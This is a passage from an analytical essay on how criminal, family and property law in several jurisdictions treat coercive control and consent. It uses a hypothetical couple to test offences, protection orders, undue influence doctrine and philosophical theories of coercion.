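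Mara might leave Joel in five years and be appalled by what happened. Section 76 does not specify when the distress must arise, so a prosecutor could argue that his behaviour caused her later distress. This argument is untested in the judgments discussed here. Its obvious weakness is that the distress must disrupt her usual activities, and by then she would be living freely. Joel would also argue that no reasonable person could have foreseen such distress in a woman who seemed happy.

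If the charge did reach the best-interests defence, it would help him that money made her anxious and he had offered to manage her accounts. He would find it harder to justify deciding her bedtime, and harder still to justify accepting her flat, because that benefited him.

The Scottish offence fits much better. Joel has made Mara dependent on him, helped to isolate her and taken over her daily activities, all of which are on its list. The definition of behaviour includes intentionally failing to say something, so a prosecutor could rely on his wounded silences if he used them to make her stay in. It would not matter that Mara never asked anyone for help.

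The prosecution would still have to prove that psychological harm was likely. A reasonable person might well think that a woman who loses her friends, her money and any say over her meals is likely to suffer for it. The defence would reply that the test concerns harm to Mara herself, and that her two years of contentment are good evidence that it was unlikely. The prosecution could answer that losing the wish to make choices, as Ashley described in Kassing and Collins's study, is itself psychological harm. Under the Act, psychological harm includes fear, alarm and distress. Other kinds can also count, but the Act does not specify whether this is one of them.

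Recklessness would depend on what Joel saw and ignored. He was affectionate whenever Mara cancelled plans, and he saw her losing her friends. If he noticed that she was becoming unable to manage without him and carried on because it suited him, a court could find him reckless. If he was merely needy and unobservant, it should probably acquit him. A Scottish conviction is therefore possible but far from certain, while an English one is very unlikely as long as Mara remains content.

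Some people will think it wrong to convict Joel in either country, because Mara, his supposed victim, has no complaint. The criminal law does punish people for creating risks that never materialise, as when a dangerous driver gets home without hitting anyone. But the driver's passengers would not usually say they had wanted to be driven that way. If Scottish prosecutors charged Joel against Mara's wishes, they would override her account of her own life to protect her freedom, with no finding that she had suffered.

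Queensland's offence would avoid some of this argument. Its definition of economic abuse includes unreasonable control that denies a person the financial autonomy she would otherwise have had, and its definition of harm includes financial harm. A Queensland prosecutor could point to the lost flat regardless of how Mara felt about losing it, but would have to prove that Joel intended to control her.

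### Recorded offences, charges and sentences

Most people convicted of these offences have behaved very differently from Joel. Ireland's first conviction came in February 2020, when a man pleaded guilty at Letterkenny Circuit Court. According to The Journal, he had phoned his partner thousands of times in four months, forced her to carry her mobile everywhere and made her prove where she was by video call. He had also assaulted her, damaged property and made threats that were recorded.

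In England and Wales, police recorded 9,053 coercive control offences in the year to March 2018 and 17,616 the following year, as Jacques (2019) reported in *Coercive control offences have almost doubled in the past year*. The annual figure has since passed 40,000. The Office for National Statistics attributed the early rise at least partly to police learning to recognise the offence, so the rise is weak evidence that the behaviour became more common.

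Few of these reports lead to a charge. Swansea Bay News, in *Local forces top the table*, gave charge rates of 11.16 per cent for South Wales Police and 8.65 per cent for Dyfed-Powys Police, the two forces whose rates had risen most in a year. The rate in the City of London had fallen to zero. A single charge can greatly change the rate of a small force with few cases, but differences between larger forces suggest that the chance of a victim's report leading to a charge depends partly on where she lives.

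National figures are more encouraging, but they cover all domestic abuse offences and do not show how often section 76 was used successfully. The Crown Prosecution Service announced that 56,964 suspects were charged in domestic abuse cases in 2025/26, six per cent more than the year before. In the year to March 2025, police recorded 816,493 domestic abuse crimes and referred 76,393 cases to prosecutors, according to the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *3.8 million people subject to domestic abuse in the last year* (2025).

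Scotland publishes clearer figures for its offence. COPFS, the Scottish prosecution service, reported in *Domestic abuse and stalking charges in Scotland 2025 – 2026* that it received 2,815 charges under the 2018 Act that year. This was 39 per cent more than the year before and well over twice the 1,065 in 2019–20, the first year of the offence. Prosecutors took 93 per cent of the charges to court. For the first time, more than half of those went through solemn procedure, in which a jury hears the case and the judge can impose heavier sentences.

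Police in New South Wales have used their state's offence much less. BOCSAR, the state's crime statistics bureau, counted 473 incidents in the offence's first eighteen months in its *Coercive Control Monitoring Report December 2025*. Police recorded harassment, monitoring or tracking in 56 per cent of these incidents, threats or intimidation in 53 per cent and financial abuse in 52 per cent. The average incident involved four kinds of controlling behaviour.

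An earlier edition of the report, covering the period to September 2025, gave the charging outcomes for 384 coercive control events. BOCSAR found that 216 of them, or 56 per cent, had led to no charge of any type. In another 153, police laid charges for other offences, most often intimidation, stalking or assault. They charged coercive control in only 15 events, and it was the sole charge in only two of those.

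Police laid nine charges in the first year, and campaigners told SBS, for its report *Why landmark coercive control laws have only led to a handful of charges*, that the legal threshold was "incredibly high". The low number is also partly a matter of timing, because the offence covers only behaviour since July 2024 and a pattern takes months to develop and document. BOCSAR found a median of 146 days between an event and a coercive control charge. Neilson (2026), in *The coercive control shift putting lawyers on notice*, reported in October that the totals had reached 682 reports, more than 40 charges and four sentences. A local court had imposed the first prison sentence in January, on Callum Fairleigh.

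New South Wales has more people than Scotland, but its total of over 40 charges in more than two years is still far below Scotland's 1,065 in its first year. The requirement to prove an intention to control may be one reason. But Scottish prosecutors can also include assaults and other violence in a charge under the 2018 Act, and some of their charges cover attacks that they would otherwise have prosecuted as serious assault. Police in New South Wales seem to charge the assault instead of coercive control. The Scottish total therefore shows that prosecutors find a course-of-conduct offence useful, but it doesn't measure how many non-violent men like Joel they prosecute.

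### The duty to record domestic abuse

Since 5 October 2026, section 56A of the Sentencing Code has required judges and magistrates in England and Wales to state when passing sentence if they believe that an offence of any kind involved domestic abuse by the offender. *Implementation of the Judicial Finding of Domestic Abuse* (2026), by the barristers' chambers QEB Hollis Whiteman, explains that court staff will then record the finding with a code, which should be easy to identify in police, probation and prison records.

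The court applies the definition in the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, which requires abusive behaviour between two people who are personally connected and both at least 16. Abuse includes controlling or coercive behaviour, economic abuse and psychological abuse, and a single incident can be enough. The victim need not have suffered serious alarm or distress. If a man smashes his partner's phone to stop her calling her sister, prosecutors may be able to prove only criminal damage, but his record can now show that the damage was part of domestic abuse.

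This could help with the problem behind Stark's objection to counting assaults, since the next officer to deal with the man will see more than a broken phone. It could also be unfair to him. The judge decides the point after conviction, and QEB Hollis Whiteman noted that nobody had yet explained how the finding would appear when an employer checks his criminal record. The chambers also expected more legal argument about the definition, and perhaps heavier sentences. The duty applies only after a conviction, so it would not affect Joel unless a prosecutor first found an offence he had committed.

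Ireland has gone further with Jennie's Law, signed in July 2026, which lets judges place certain domestic violence convictions, including those for coercive control, on a public register. A victim's agreement to the control is not a defence to the charge, but The Journal reported that the court needs her consent before it can publish the judgment.

### Whether coercive control should be a crime

The simplest objection is that older criminal law already covers the worst of this behaviour. In New South Wales, BOCSAR found that 59 per cent of recorded coercive control incidents came with another offence, such as stalking or assault. Police recorded no other offence in the remaining 41 per cent, where they might previously have told the victim that no crime had taken place. But police had charged coercive control on its own only twice by September 2025, so the offence adds little punishment for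 purely non-violent control.

The offence may also help victims recognise the abuse. For years, Fairleigh's victim had lived with his accusations and his efforts to cut her off from family and friends. According to Neilson, she first learned that coercive control existed when she called the police because he had locked her out of their flat. A woman who has come to accept her partner's rules as normal may need someone in authority to tell her that they are not. How often the offence has this effect is unknown, and a public information campaign might achieve some of it without a new crime.

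Critics also argue that the offence is too vague, because people cannot know in advance when an overbearing husband becomes a criminal. All five laws limit the offence, for example by requiring proof of a serious effect, intention or recklessness, and all but Ireland's include a defence for reasonable behaviour. These limits protect ordinary couples quite well but exclude many real victims, and none of the five legislatures has found wording that avoids both problems.

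Coercive control is hard to prove because most of it happens at home and much of it looks harmless in isolation. In the Law Society of Scotland's *Domestic abuse redefined*, commentators doubted whether prosecutors could gather enough evidence. Proof is harder in Scotland than in England because the prosecution normally needs evidence from more than one source. Prosecutors took no action on only 50 of the 2,815 charges they received in 2025–26, which suggests that these fears were exaggerated. However, the police had already filtered out their weakest cases, and the figure doesn't show how many charges led to convictions. Phones and bank accounts now leave far better records of control than existed when most domestic abuse laws were written, and the man convicted at Letterkenny had himself produced much of the evidence against him.

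A more serious worry is that police will arrest the victim. To protect herself, she may check her abuser's phone, hide money from him or refuse to let him take the children, and he can describe this as control. If she is angry when the police arrive and he is calm, they may believe him. The New South Wales legislature required a review of whether the offence leads police to misidentify victims as perpetrators.

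Supporters reply that an officer who has to examine the whole relationship is less likely to make this mistake than one who looks only at the latest fight. The Scottish figures give this some support. Men were the accused in 92 per cent of charges under the 2018 Act, compared with 85 per cent of all domestic abuse charges. If police were using the new offence to charge many women who had fought back, men's share of charges under the Act would probably be the lower of the two. But these figures cannot show how many of the women charged were really victims, or how many of the men were misidentified by police in same-sex couples or after false complaints.

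The effect on minorities is harder to assess. A new offence gives the police more power over communities that may already distrust them, and victims who fear the police are less likely to call them and may cooperate less when they come. The New South Wales statute therefore requires a review to consider the effect on Aboriginal people, culturally and linguistically diverse people and LGBTQI+ people. The statute is also meant to protect them, and it treats stopping someone from taking part in cultural or spiritual ceremonies, or from expressing her cultural identity, as potentially abusive. BOCSAR's headline figures break victims down by sex (94 per cent are women), but they do not show how the offence affects Aboriginal women.

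The first statutory review was due to begin after July 2026, and ministers have until July 2027 to publish its findings. They must use trial transcripts as well as statistics, and must consider whether to extend the offence to recklessness and to relationships other than intimate partnerships. Extending it to recklessness would bring New South Wales closer to Scots law and make a man like Joel easier to convict. It would also make it easier to convict a frightened woman who had tried to control a dangerous partner's movements, so the findings on misidentification should come before any decision to widen the offence.

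## Family and property law: orders, agreements and undue influence

Mara would need to go to a civil court to get her flat back. If she and Joel had a child, a family court might have to decide where the child should live. Judges in both courts need less proof than a jury does.

### Patterns of behaviour in the family court

In 2019–20, parents in England and Wales made 55,253 applications for a court to settle a dispute about their children. By a rough estimate, at least 40 per cent of such cases involve allegations of domestic abuse. Both figures come from the Court of Appeal's *Re H-N and Others (children)* (2021), which decided four of the cases together and gave general guidance on the rest.

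Judges had usually asked a parent who alleged abuse to list the incidents in a table called a Scott Schedule, with the other parent's answers alongside. They often shortened the list to save time. In one of the four cases, the parents had to limit themselves to ten allegations, and the trial judge then cut these to three. If a mother proves three incidents, the court may treat them as the whole history of the relationship, which is the same problem Stark sees in counting assaults.

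The Court of Appeal held that where a parent alleges a pattern of coercive or controlling behaviour, and the court needs to establish the facts, the pattern should be the main issue. Judges should examine individual incidents for what they reveal about the pattern, unless an incident, such as an alleged rape, is serious enough to need its own decision. They should also ask both parents to describe the relationship overall. The appeal judges wanted courts to move away from Scott Schedules but left others to design a replacement. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 12J*, which sets out the procedure for these cases, judges should still consider using a Scott Schedule.

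The appeal judges also endorsed *F v M* (2021), a High Court judgment from two months earlier. In *Coercive control in the family courts*, Ciborowska (2021) called it one of the first reported family cases to deal with coercive control comprehensively. A father had applied for contact with his children, and the mother relied on his treatment of both her and his new wife. According to the case summary PHB's *F v M [2021] EWFC 4*, both women became isolated from their families and friends, came under pressure to leave their education and careers within weeks of meeting him, and married him in secret.

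A woman who leaves her course and marries a man in secret may simply have fallen in love, but that explanation becomes much less convincing when a second woman does the same with the same man. By comparing the two relationships, a judge can learn something about how the man obtains agreement without rejecting either woman's account of her feelings. This requires finding an earlier or later partner, and nobody knows of one in Joel's case.

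Practice Direction 12J defines controlling behaviour as acts "designed to make a person subordinate and/or dependent" by isolating her, exploiting her resources, depriving her of what she needs to resist or escape, and regulating her everyday behaviour. Joel did most of these things, but the word "designed" means his purpose also matters. The Court of Appeal warned that directive, stubborn or selfish behaviour is not always abuse, and that much depends on the person's intention and the harm caused. A family judge might decide that Joel was needy and had no such purpose.

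### The civil standard of proof

A parent who alleges abuse has to prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it more likely than not happened. A judge who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a father raped the mother must treat the rape as a fact when deciding about contact, although a juror who thought the same at his criminal trial would have to acquit him. Both decisions can be correct, so a father who has been acquitted may still lose contact with his children because of the same allegation.

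The lower standard reflects the harm that a mistake in either direction can do. If a judge wrongly rejects an allegation of abuse, she must then assess the danger as though the abuse had not happened, and may send a child to stay with an abuser. If she wrongly accepts it, a child may lose a good parent.

Family judges also do not have to fit the facts into criminal categories. In *Re H-N*, the appeal judges said that the line between consent and submission, which causes difficulty in rape trials, may matter less when a court is looking for a pattern of abuse. A judge can find that a man's treatment of his partner was profoundly abusive without deciding whether each sexual act was rape.

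A lower standard of proof would help a woman whose partner denies what he did. It would help less in Mara's case, because she and Joel would give much the same account of their two years together. The dispute would be about whether those facts amount to abuse, which the lower standard does not resolve.

### When an abused parent agrees

Parents can ask a judge to approve an arrangement they have agreed on and make it a consent order. An abused mother may agree to let the father have the child at weekends because she is afraid of him, or because she has come to believe he is the better parent.

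A victim's agreement to arrangements for a child does not bind the court, because the judge has to decide what is best for the child. Practice Direction 12J requires the judge to scrutinise any agreed arrangement carefully. The judge must not make a consent order unless both parents are in court, the initial safeguarding checks are complete and an officer of Cafcass, the body that advises family courts on children's welfare, has spoken to each parent separately. These conditions apply unless the judge is satisfied that there is no risk of harm to the child or the other parent. If abuse has occurred, the judge can order contact only if satisfied that the child and the parent caring for the child will be as safe as possible before, during and after it.

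Speaking to the parents separately gives a frightened mother a chance to say she is afraid. It protects her less if she sincerely wants the arrangement, because she will tell the officer that in private too. The judge can still refuse the order because of the other evidence. None of these checks apply if the parents make an arrangement between themselves and never go to court.

In *Re B-B*, one of the cases in *Re H-N*, a mother challenged a consent order she had agreed to. She had accused the father of rape, violence and control, including listening to her phone calls. The court had repeatedly postponed the trial of both parents' allegations. In March 2019 an exasperated judge told her that "if this goes on the child will be taken into care and adopted", and she wept in court. When the case came back before him in August, he questioned whether he needed to hear the allegations and refused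 to consider the allegation of controlling behaviour as drafted. The parents then agreed the terms of the order, and he congratulated them.

The father's counsel pointed out that five months had passed, that the mother had had the same barrister throughout, and that she had filed no statement explaining why she agreed. The Court of Appeal still set the order aside. It inferred that she had settled because of the extreme anxiety the judge had caused her in March. However, it called the facts exceptional and said a party would normally have to produce evidence of such a link.

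The decision shows appeal judges looking back several months to explain an agreement that seemed unobjectionable at the time, even though the woman had a lawyer with her. It does not establish that an abuser's influence would undo a consent order in the same way, because the pressure came from the judge, not the father, and no court had yet decided whether he had abused her.

### Protection orders against the victim's wishes

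Courts throughout England and Wales have been able to make domestic abuse protection orders since 25 November 2026, according to The Barrister's *Domestic Abuse Protection Orders roll out nationally from 25* (2026). Under the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021*, a court must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that an adult has been abusive towards a personally connected person aged 16 or over. The order must also be necessary and proportionate to protect that person from him. It can prohibit contact, exclude him from a shared home or require him to take steps such as attending a programme. Breaching it without reasonable excuse is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

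A court can make a domestic abuse protection order against the wishes of the person it protects. Under section 33 of the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021*, the court must consider any opinion of hers that it knows about, but does not need her consent. She need not apply for the order herself, because the police can, as can anyone else who has the court's permission. A judge can also make an order without an application in family proceedings between the couple, or at the end of a criminal trial, even if the jury acquits. The court needs her consent only to impose electronic monitoring that would be impracticable without her cooperation.

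In *Chief Constable of Cleveland Police v Jemmett* (2024), the High Court explained why a victim's refusal should not be decisive. The case concerned an earlier type of order, which dealt with violence and threats and lasted no more than 28 days. A district judge had found that a man was violent to his partner but refused to make an order because she did not want one and the judge predicted that she would not take advantage of it. KBW Chambers' *High Court gives important guidance on police applications for DVPOs* (2024) reports that Mr Justice Fordham held this prediction to be an error of law. An order gives the victim a short period of safety to make her own decisions, and it serves that purpose even if she then returns to her abuser.

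Fordham also held that courts should not make the victim responsible for the order. The College of Policing's *Using domestic violence protection notices and domestic violence protection orders* had similarly stated that applying for an order against her wishes can relieve her of responsibility for acting against her abuser. If he could escape an order by persuading her to oppose it, he would have a strong reason to pressure her.

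KBW Chambers, whose barrister acted for the police, thought the reasoning would help with new short-term orders. It is much harder to apply to long ones, because a few weeks apart may help a woman think for herself, but a contact ban lasting several years would take the decision away from her. The *Domestic Abuse Act 2021* sets no maximum length for most requirements, so the courts will have to use the proportionality test to prevent this.

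The new orders fit Joel's case better than the criminal offence in section 76, because a court can make one without finding that Mara was distressed. Economic abuse includes any behaviour with a substantial adverse effect on someone's ability to acquire, use or maintain money or property. The police could argue that Joel's behaviour meets this definition because Mara cannot spend her own wages without his approval. Joel would reply that she could ask for her cards back at any time.

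Even if the court found him abusive, a ban on contact would be hard to justify while Mara was content and in no physical danger. An order that he return her cards and stop managing her accounts would interfere much less with the relationship. Whether he obeyed it would also be useful evidence for the court.

It is uncertain whether the orders work. In the Home Office announcement *Strongest ever protections for domestic abuse victims rolled out*, ministers said that the orders had protected more than 3,000 victims in two years of pilots. But the Ministry of Justice told Channel 4 News' *Explained* that 40 per cent of the orders in Greater Manchester had already been breached. This means that many abusers disobeyed the orders, but it does not prove that the orders failed, since some breaches may have come to light because officers there were looking for them.

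### California's definition

California judges use the civil definition in section 6320 of the Family Code when someone asks for a domestic violence restraining order. Since 2021 it has included coercive control, which it defines as a pattern of behaviour that "in purpose or effect unreasonably interferes with a person's free will and personal liberty". Examples include isolating someone from friends and relatives, and controlling their finances, movements or daily behaviour.

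The words "or effect" mean that a Californian judge need not find that Joel set out to dominate Mara. Unlike the English definitions, this one also refers directly to free will, and a judge could say that Joel interfered with Mara's. But section 6320 lists coercive control as one way of disturbing a person's peace, which it describes as destroying her mental or emotional calm, and Joel's lawyer could argue that Mara's calm is intact. Mara would also ordinarily have to ask for the order herself.

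### Adults who have capacity but are not free to decide

The English High Court can also protect adults under its inherent jurisdiction, meaning powers that do not depend on an Act of Parliament. The leading case is *DL v A Local Authority* (2012). DL was a man in his fifties who lived with his elderly parents. The local authority alleged that he was violent and threatening towards them, controlled who could visit, and tried to make his father transfer the house to him and to make his mother move into a care home. It sought an injunction to restrain him, although his mother did not want proceedings against him.

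The Court of Appeal held that the High Court could protect a vulnerable adult who has mental capacity but cannot choose freely because of constraint, coercion or undue influence. The judges treated the parents as having capacity, so the Mental Capacity Act 2005 gave no power to make decisions for them. They rejected DL's argument that Parliament had intended that Act to be the whole law on the subject, which would have left capable adults to decide for themselves.

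DL's objection was serious, because the 2005 Act protects a person's right to make unwise decisions, and a judge could easily defeat that right if allowed to override any decision a relative had influenced. The Court of Appeal answered that the power exists to restore a person's autonomy, chiefly by restraining whoever is interfering with it. An injunction against DL would let his parents decide about their house without his interference.

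That answer is convincing if the influence ends when the person exerting it leaves. But Mara might keep wanting what Joel wants for months after he left. A court might also hesitate to call her vulnerable. The local authority would probably need evidence that she could no longer make decisions without him before a judge would intervene against her wishes.

### Undue influence, step by step

None of these orders would by itself return the flat. To recover it, Mara would need to rely on the doctrine of undue influence. In *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), Lord Eldon said that the question was "how the intention was produced", not whether a woman who had given away her property knew what she was doing.

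The modern rules on undue influence come from *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals. Most concerned wives who had mortgaged the family home to secure their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls distinguished two forms of undue influence. The first is improper pressure, such as unlawful threats. The second, less obvious form occurs when one person has gained influence over another through their relationship and takes unfair advantage of it, even without a threat or lie.

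Undue influence is difficult to prove directly, because it may have built up in private over years. The claimant can therefore rely on a rebuttable presumption, for which she has to prove that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, usually over her financial affairs. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law presumes the influence. It does not do so for couples, married or unmarried, so Mara would have to prove that she relied on Joel.

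The claimant must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence behind every gift from a child to a parent. The court asks whether the gift is too large to be explained by the ordinary motives of affection, family or charity. The gift of a person's only home usually needs an explanation, unlike a watch given for a birthday.

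If she proves both, the court will infer undue influence unless the recipient produces enough evidence that she made the gift of her own free and independent will. This is fair because he took part in the relationship and benefited from the gift, so he ought to be able to explain it.

### What legal advice can show

Recipients often point out that the giver had independent legal advice. A solicitor who met her alone can confirm that she knew what she was signing and what she might lose. That is strong evidence against a claim that her partner misled her about the document.

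Lord Nicholls held in *Etridge* that advice does not necessarily show that the person who received it acted freely, because someone can fully understand a gift and still make it under another person's influence. The value of the advice depends on the circumstances, including whether the solicitor knew about the relationship and whether the person advised could act on the advice.

The High Court of Australia dealt with an extreme example in *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017). Ms Thorne was 36 and living in the Middle East when she met Mr Kennedy on a website. He was a 67-year-old Australian property developer worth at least 18 million Australian dollars. She moved to Australia to marry him. Shortly before the wedding, after her family had arrived, he told her that it would not go ahead unless she signed an agreement that would give her 50,000 dollars if they separated after three years. A solicitor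 told her that the agreement was entirely inappropriate and that she should not sign it. She signed it four days before the wedding and a very similar one afterwards.

The High Court upheld the trial judge's decision to set both agreements aside. Most of the judges found undue influence, and all of them found unconscionable conduct, which in Australian law means taking unfair advantage of someone at a special disadvantage. Thorne had understood and believed the advice, but she had no home, job or right to remain in Australia without Kennedy, and she felt she had no choice. Her solicitor's warning also counted against Kennedy, because it showed that she had signed knowing the terms were terrible.

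Many people sign bad agreements because they want to get married, and a rich man is entitled to protect his property. The Australian judges therefore considered several facts together, including whether the terms were negotiable, how much time Kennedy's fiancée had to think, and the difference in the couple's wealth. Kennedy could have asked for an agreement months earlier, before she gave up her life elsewhere.

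### Mara's transfer of the flat

A claim by Mara would begin well. Joel managed her accounts and decided what she spent, so she could easily prove that she trusted him with her finances. The flat was her home and probably her largest asset, and she received nothing for it. Couples who want to share ownership of a home can put it into joint names. Giving Joel the whole flat left Mara dependent on him for somewhere to live, and a judge would want to know why she did it.

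Joel would then have to show that she acted freely. He could point out that he never threatened or deceived her, but the absence of threats would not defeat the claim, because influence of this kind does not depend on them. He could also point out that she understood the transfer, but after *Etridge* that would not be enough. Finally, he could point out that she said she was happy. Her happiness would carry more weight, but the judge would ask whether it came from the same two years of influence as the gift.

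If a woman gave her flat to a partner who had taken over her money, he could better defend the gift if she had taken advice from a solicitor who saw her alone, knew how the couple lived, and suggested alternatives such as joint ownership or a will. It would help still more if she had reasons that did not come from him, for example if she had talked of giving him the flat before he took over her money. Without such evidence, she would probably recover the flat. The woman in *Waller-Edwards*, who had exchanged her savings and home for her partner's property, also established undue influence. The Supreme Court held that the lender should have been alert to the risk because part of a joint loan was paying off his own debts.

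While Mara has capacity, neither her sister nor the police can bring the claim for her. She also has to bring it reasonably soon after she is free of Joel's influence. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given it most of her property. The Court of Appeal accepted that she had been under the influence of its superior, but refused to return what was left because she had waited about six years after leaving to sue. A claim also becomes harder if Joel sells the flat to a buyer who does not know how he got it.

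### Protection and an adult's own choice

The doctrine of undue influence creates a risk for people who have done nothing wrong. A man who looks after his partner's money at her request and later accepts a generous gift from her may have to justify it years afterwards to a court that sees only the paperwork, even if she gave it freely and regretted it when he left her. Lord Nicholls recognised part of this danger when he said that conduct to be expected of a reasonable husband should not by itself be treated as undue influence.

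The risk is tolerable because Joel would lose only a gift, and he would not go to prison or get a criminal record. If Mara truly wants him to have the flat after the court sets the transfer aside, she can take advice, wait until he no longer runs her life and sign a new one. But if the court wrongly rejected her claim, she could lose her home and might never afford another.

A protection order or injunction made against Mara's wishes is harder to defend, because she would lose something she still wants. It is easiest to justify when it is brief and restrains Joel more than it restrains her. A judge could give her back control of her money and bar him from discussing the flat with her for a few weeks. That might be long enough for her to see her old friends and speak to a solicitor alone. If she still wanted Joel to keep the flat, the law of undue influence would not oblige her to reclaim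 it.

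## The markers these laws share, and why they might defeat consent

Mara could probably recover her flat in a civil court, but an English jury would very likely acquit Joel of controlling her, because a civil claimant and a prosecutor have to prove different things about the same two years. Even so, the laws described so far rely on a shared set of facts, which can be grouped into nine markers.

### Nine markers

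In a relationship of trust or dependence, one person relies on the other for something important, such as care, money or marks. Conduct is repeated when the influencer acts on the victim many times, so that no single act explains the result. Isolation is the loss of friends, relatives and advisers who might have given her another view. Monitoring and regulation of daily choices means watching what she does or setting rules for it, as with the tracking app in *Sands* or Joel's decisions about Mara's bedtime.

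Escalation by small steps means each request goes only a little further than the last, as in the desensitisation stage of grooming. An exit is obstructed when refusing or leaving would bring serious harm or danger, even if nobody physically stops the victim. The influencer has an advantage if he gains from what she agreed to, as Joel gained a flat. Knowledge covers what he knew about his effect on her and what he should have known, though some laws also require an intention to control. The effect on the victim may be fear, distress, a loss of freedom to refuse, or just the decision itself.

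In the table below, "required" means the case fails without the marker. "Evidence" means a court can use the marker to help prove something else. "Ignored" means the marker has no role under the rule, though a lawyer might mention it as background.

| Marker | Status rules for children | Rape (section 1) | English coercive control offence | Scottish offence | Family courts | Undue influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
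| Trust or dependence | Required for position-of-trust offences only | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Required |
| Repeated conduct | Ignored | Evidence | Required | Required | Evidence | Evidence |
| Isolation | Ignored | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| Monitoring and regulation | Ignored | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| Small steps | Ignored | Evidence | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
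| Obstructed exit | Ignored | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| Advantage to the influencer | Ignored | Ignored | Evidence against his defence | Evidence against his defence | Evidence | Required |
| Knowledge | Required about age, if the child is 13 or over | Required about her consent | Required | Required, as intention or recklessness | Evidence | Ignored for the recipient |
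| Effect on the victim | Ignored | Required, as a lack of free agreement | Required, as fear or serious distress | Evidence of likely harm | Evidence | Required, but presumed until he disproves it |

The undue influence column covers a claimant who relies on the presumption and has no direct proof of pressure. Both coercive control offences also require a particular kind of relationship, such as marriage, but they don't require the victim to have trusted or depended on the defendant. Under the status rules, jurors can ignore grooming, but it becomes relevant when the judge passes sentence.

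None of the laws in the table requires proof of isolation, monitoring, small steps or obstructed exit, although Stark and the psychologists who study grooming described these methods in the most detail. Legislators have good reason to treat them as evidence rather than requirements. If prosecutors always had to prove isolation, an abuser could avoid conviction by letting his partner keep one friend. But this approach gives judges and jurors little guidance on how much weight each method deserves.

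Counting markers would not solve this, because a couple happily married for forty years also depend on each other, influence each other daily and benefit from each other's generosity, and either would find it painful to leave. To know when the markers matter, a court needs some idea of why they should defeat agreement.

### Three hard cases

There are four plausible explanations, and each can be tried on people whose situations look a little like Mara's.

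An explanation of why grooming defeats consent is too broad if it would also defeat agreements that should stand, such as those in the following cases. A suitor spends a year winning a woman over with dinners, letters and persistence, and she agrees to marry him. A therapist treats a man who is terrified of dogs by showing him a photograph of one, then having him sit near a dog behind a fence, and eventually persuading him to stroke it. The therapist relies on trust, repetition and small steps, and earns a fee. A good piano teacher does much the same to bring a reluctant pupil to love practising.

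The remaining case is harder because people disagree about the right answer. A woman leaves a controlling partner after ten years. She has her own home, money and friends again, and she still says she freely agreed to everything. The complainant in *Taylor* was in a similar position when she told the jury, decades after leaving the school, that she had consented.

### Impaired capacity

Prolonged control might damage a person's ability to decide. Ashley, a survivor in the Australian study, said she had lost even the desire to make choices. If a drunk person's agreement can be invalid, perhaps the agreement of someone in Ashley's condition should be too.

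This explanation works well for therapy and teaching, because a good therapist or teacher leaves people better able to decide for themselves. It works less well for courtship, because people in love are often poor judges of the person they love. If courts treated infatuation as incapacity, many ordinary marriages would be invalid.

In an interview published by the University of Oxford (2026), the philosopher Quill Kukla accepted that autonomy is always a matter of degree. Kukla also objected to treating uncertainty as a lack of consent, since fewer people might have come out as queer if they had been told to distrust any desire they were unsure of. If autonomy comes in degrees, Mara's may well have shrunk over two years. But a judge would still have to decide how much is too little to consent, and she easily passes the existing legal test of capacity.

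Only the effect on the victim is essential here. Isolation and regulation of her daily life could help show how the damage came about, but the influencer's advantage and knowledge would make no difference. An illness that did the same damage would invalidate her agreement just as surely. This indifference to the cause is a serious weakness, because Joel's part in bringing about the agreement is what makes the case troubling.

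If the woman who left has recovered her judgement, her present opinion deserves respect, but it is an opinion about a period when she may have been impaired. This explanation gives a court no way to tell whether she is right about that period.

### Removed alternatives

A robber's victim can usually think clearly, but her agreement to hand over her purse is not valid because the robber has removed the option of keeping it and staying safe.

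In *Reconceiving Coercion-Based Criminal Defenses*, Galoob and Sheley (2022) call the usual version of this idea in US law the wrongful pressure model, and trace it to the philosophers Robert Nozick and Alan Wertheimer. Under this model, one person coerces another if he threatens to leave her worse off than she is entitled to be, and she gives in because of the pressure she feels.

The model covers some threats that statutes omit. Ferzan (2018), in *Consent and Coercion*, describes a 1990 Montana case in which a high school principal threatened to stop a student from graduating unless she performed oral sex on him. Under the state's statute, this kind of threat did not invalidate consent. Under the model it plainly does, assuming the student had earned the right to graduate.

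The model also gives a sensible result for courtship. A suitor who tells a woman he will leave unless she marries him may put her under great pressure, but she has no right to his company. Joel would be cleared under the model for the same reason, since he was not obliged to be cheerful, even though his silences hurt Mara.

Galoob and Sheley think the model fails in cases of coercive control. They were writing about abused people who commit crimes and want a defence, so their argument needs some adapting to apply to consent. Their main example is G.M., a woman from the Dominican Republic whose husband in New York beat her, raped her and imprisoned her for whole weekends. He made her sell sex and buy crack cocaine for him, and police arrested her six times in 1997 and 1998. Galoob and Sheley then change the facts to test the model.

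Suppose the husband remarks, to nobody in particular, that it would be nice to have some drugs that evening, and G.M. goes out to get them because years of abuse have taught her what he wants. Under the model, he has not coerced her because he made no threat. Yet he has at least as much control over her as a man who still needs to make threats.

Now suppose she feels no pressure when he makes the remark, because she has adopted his goals. Under the model, this again does not count as coercion, even though the husband's abuse is the reason she feels no pressure.

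The last change concerns the comparison with what she is entitled to, or would otherwise have had. Suppose someone else would have forced her into the same crimes if she had never met her husband. Then he has made her no worse off than she would otherwise have been, which seems to imply that nobody can coerce a person who is already oppressed.

The variation in which G.M. adopts her husband's goals is closest to Mara's case, but much of its force may come from the beatings. Most readers will agree that a man who disfigured his wife has coerced her, however willing she now seems, but it is much less clear that they would say the same of a man who had only sulked.

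Galoob and Sheley prefer what the philosopher Scott Anderson called the enforcement approach. On this view, coercion means using power to determine what another person will or will not do. The clearest example is imprisonment. A prisoner is locked in whether or not she feels confined. Coercion is wrong, on this account, because it takes over the person's decision. An adviser who tells someone that a course of action would be good for her changes her reasons but leaves the decision to her.

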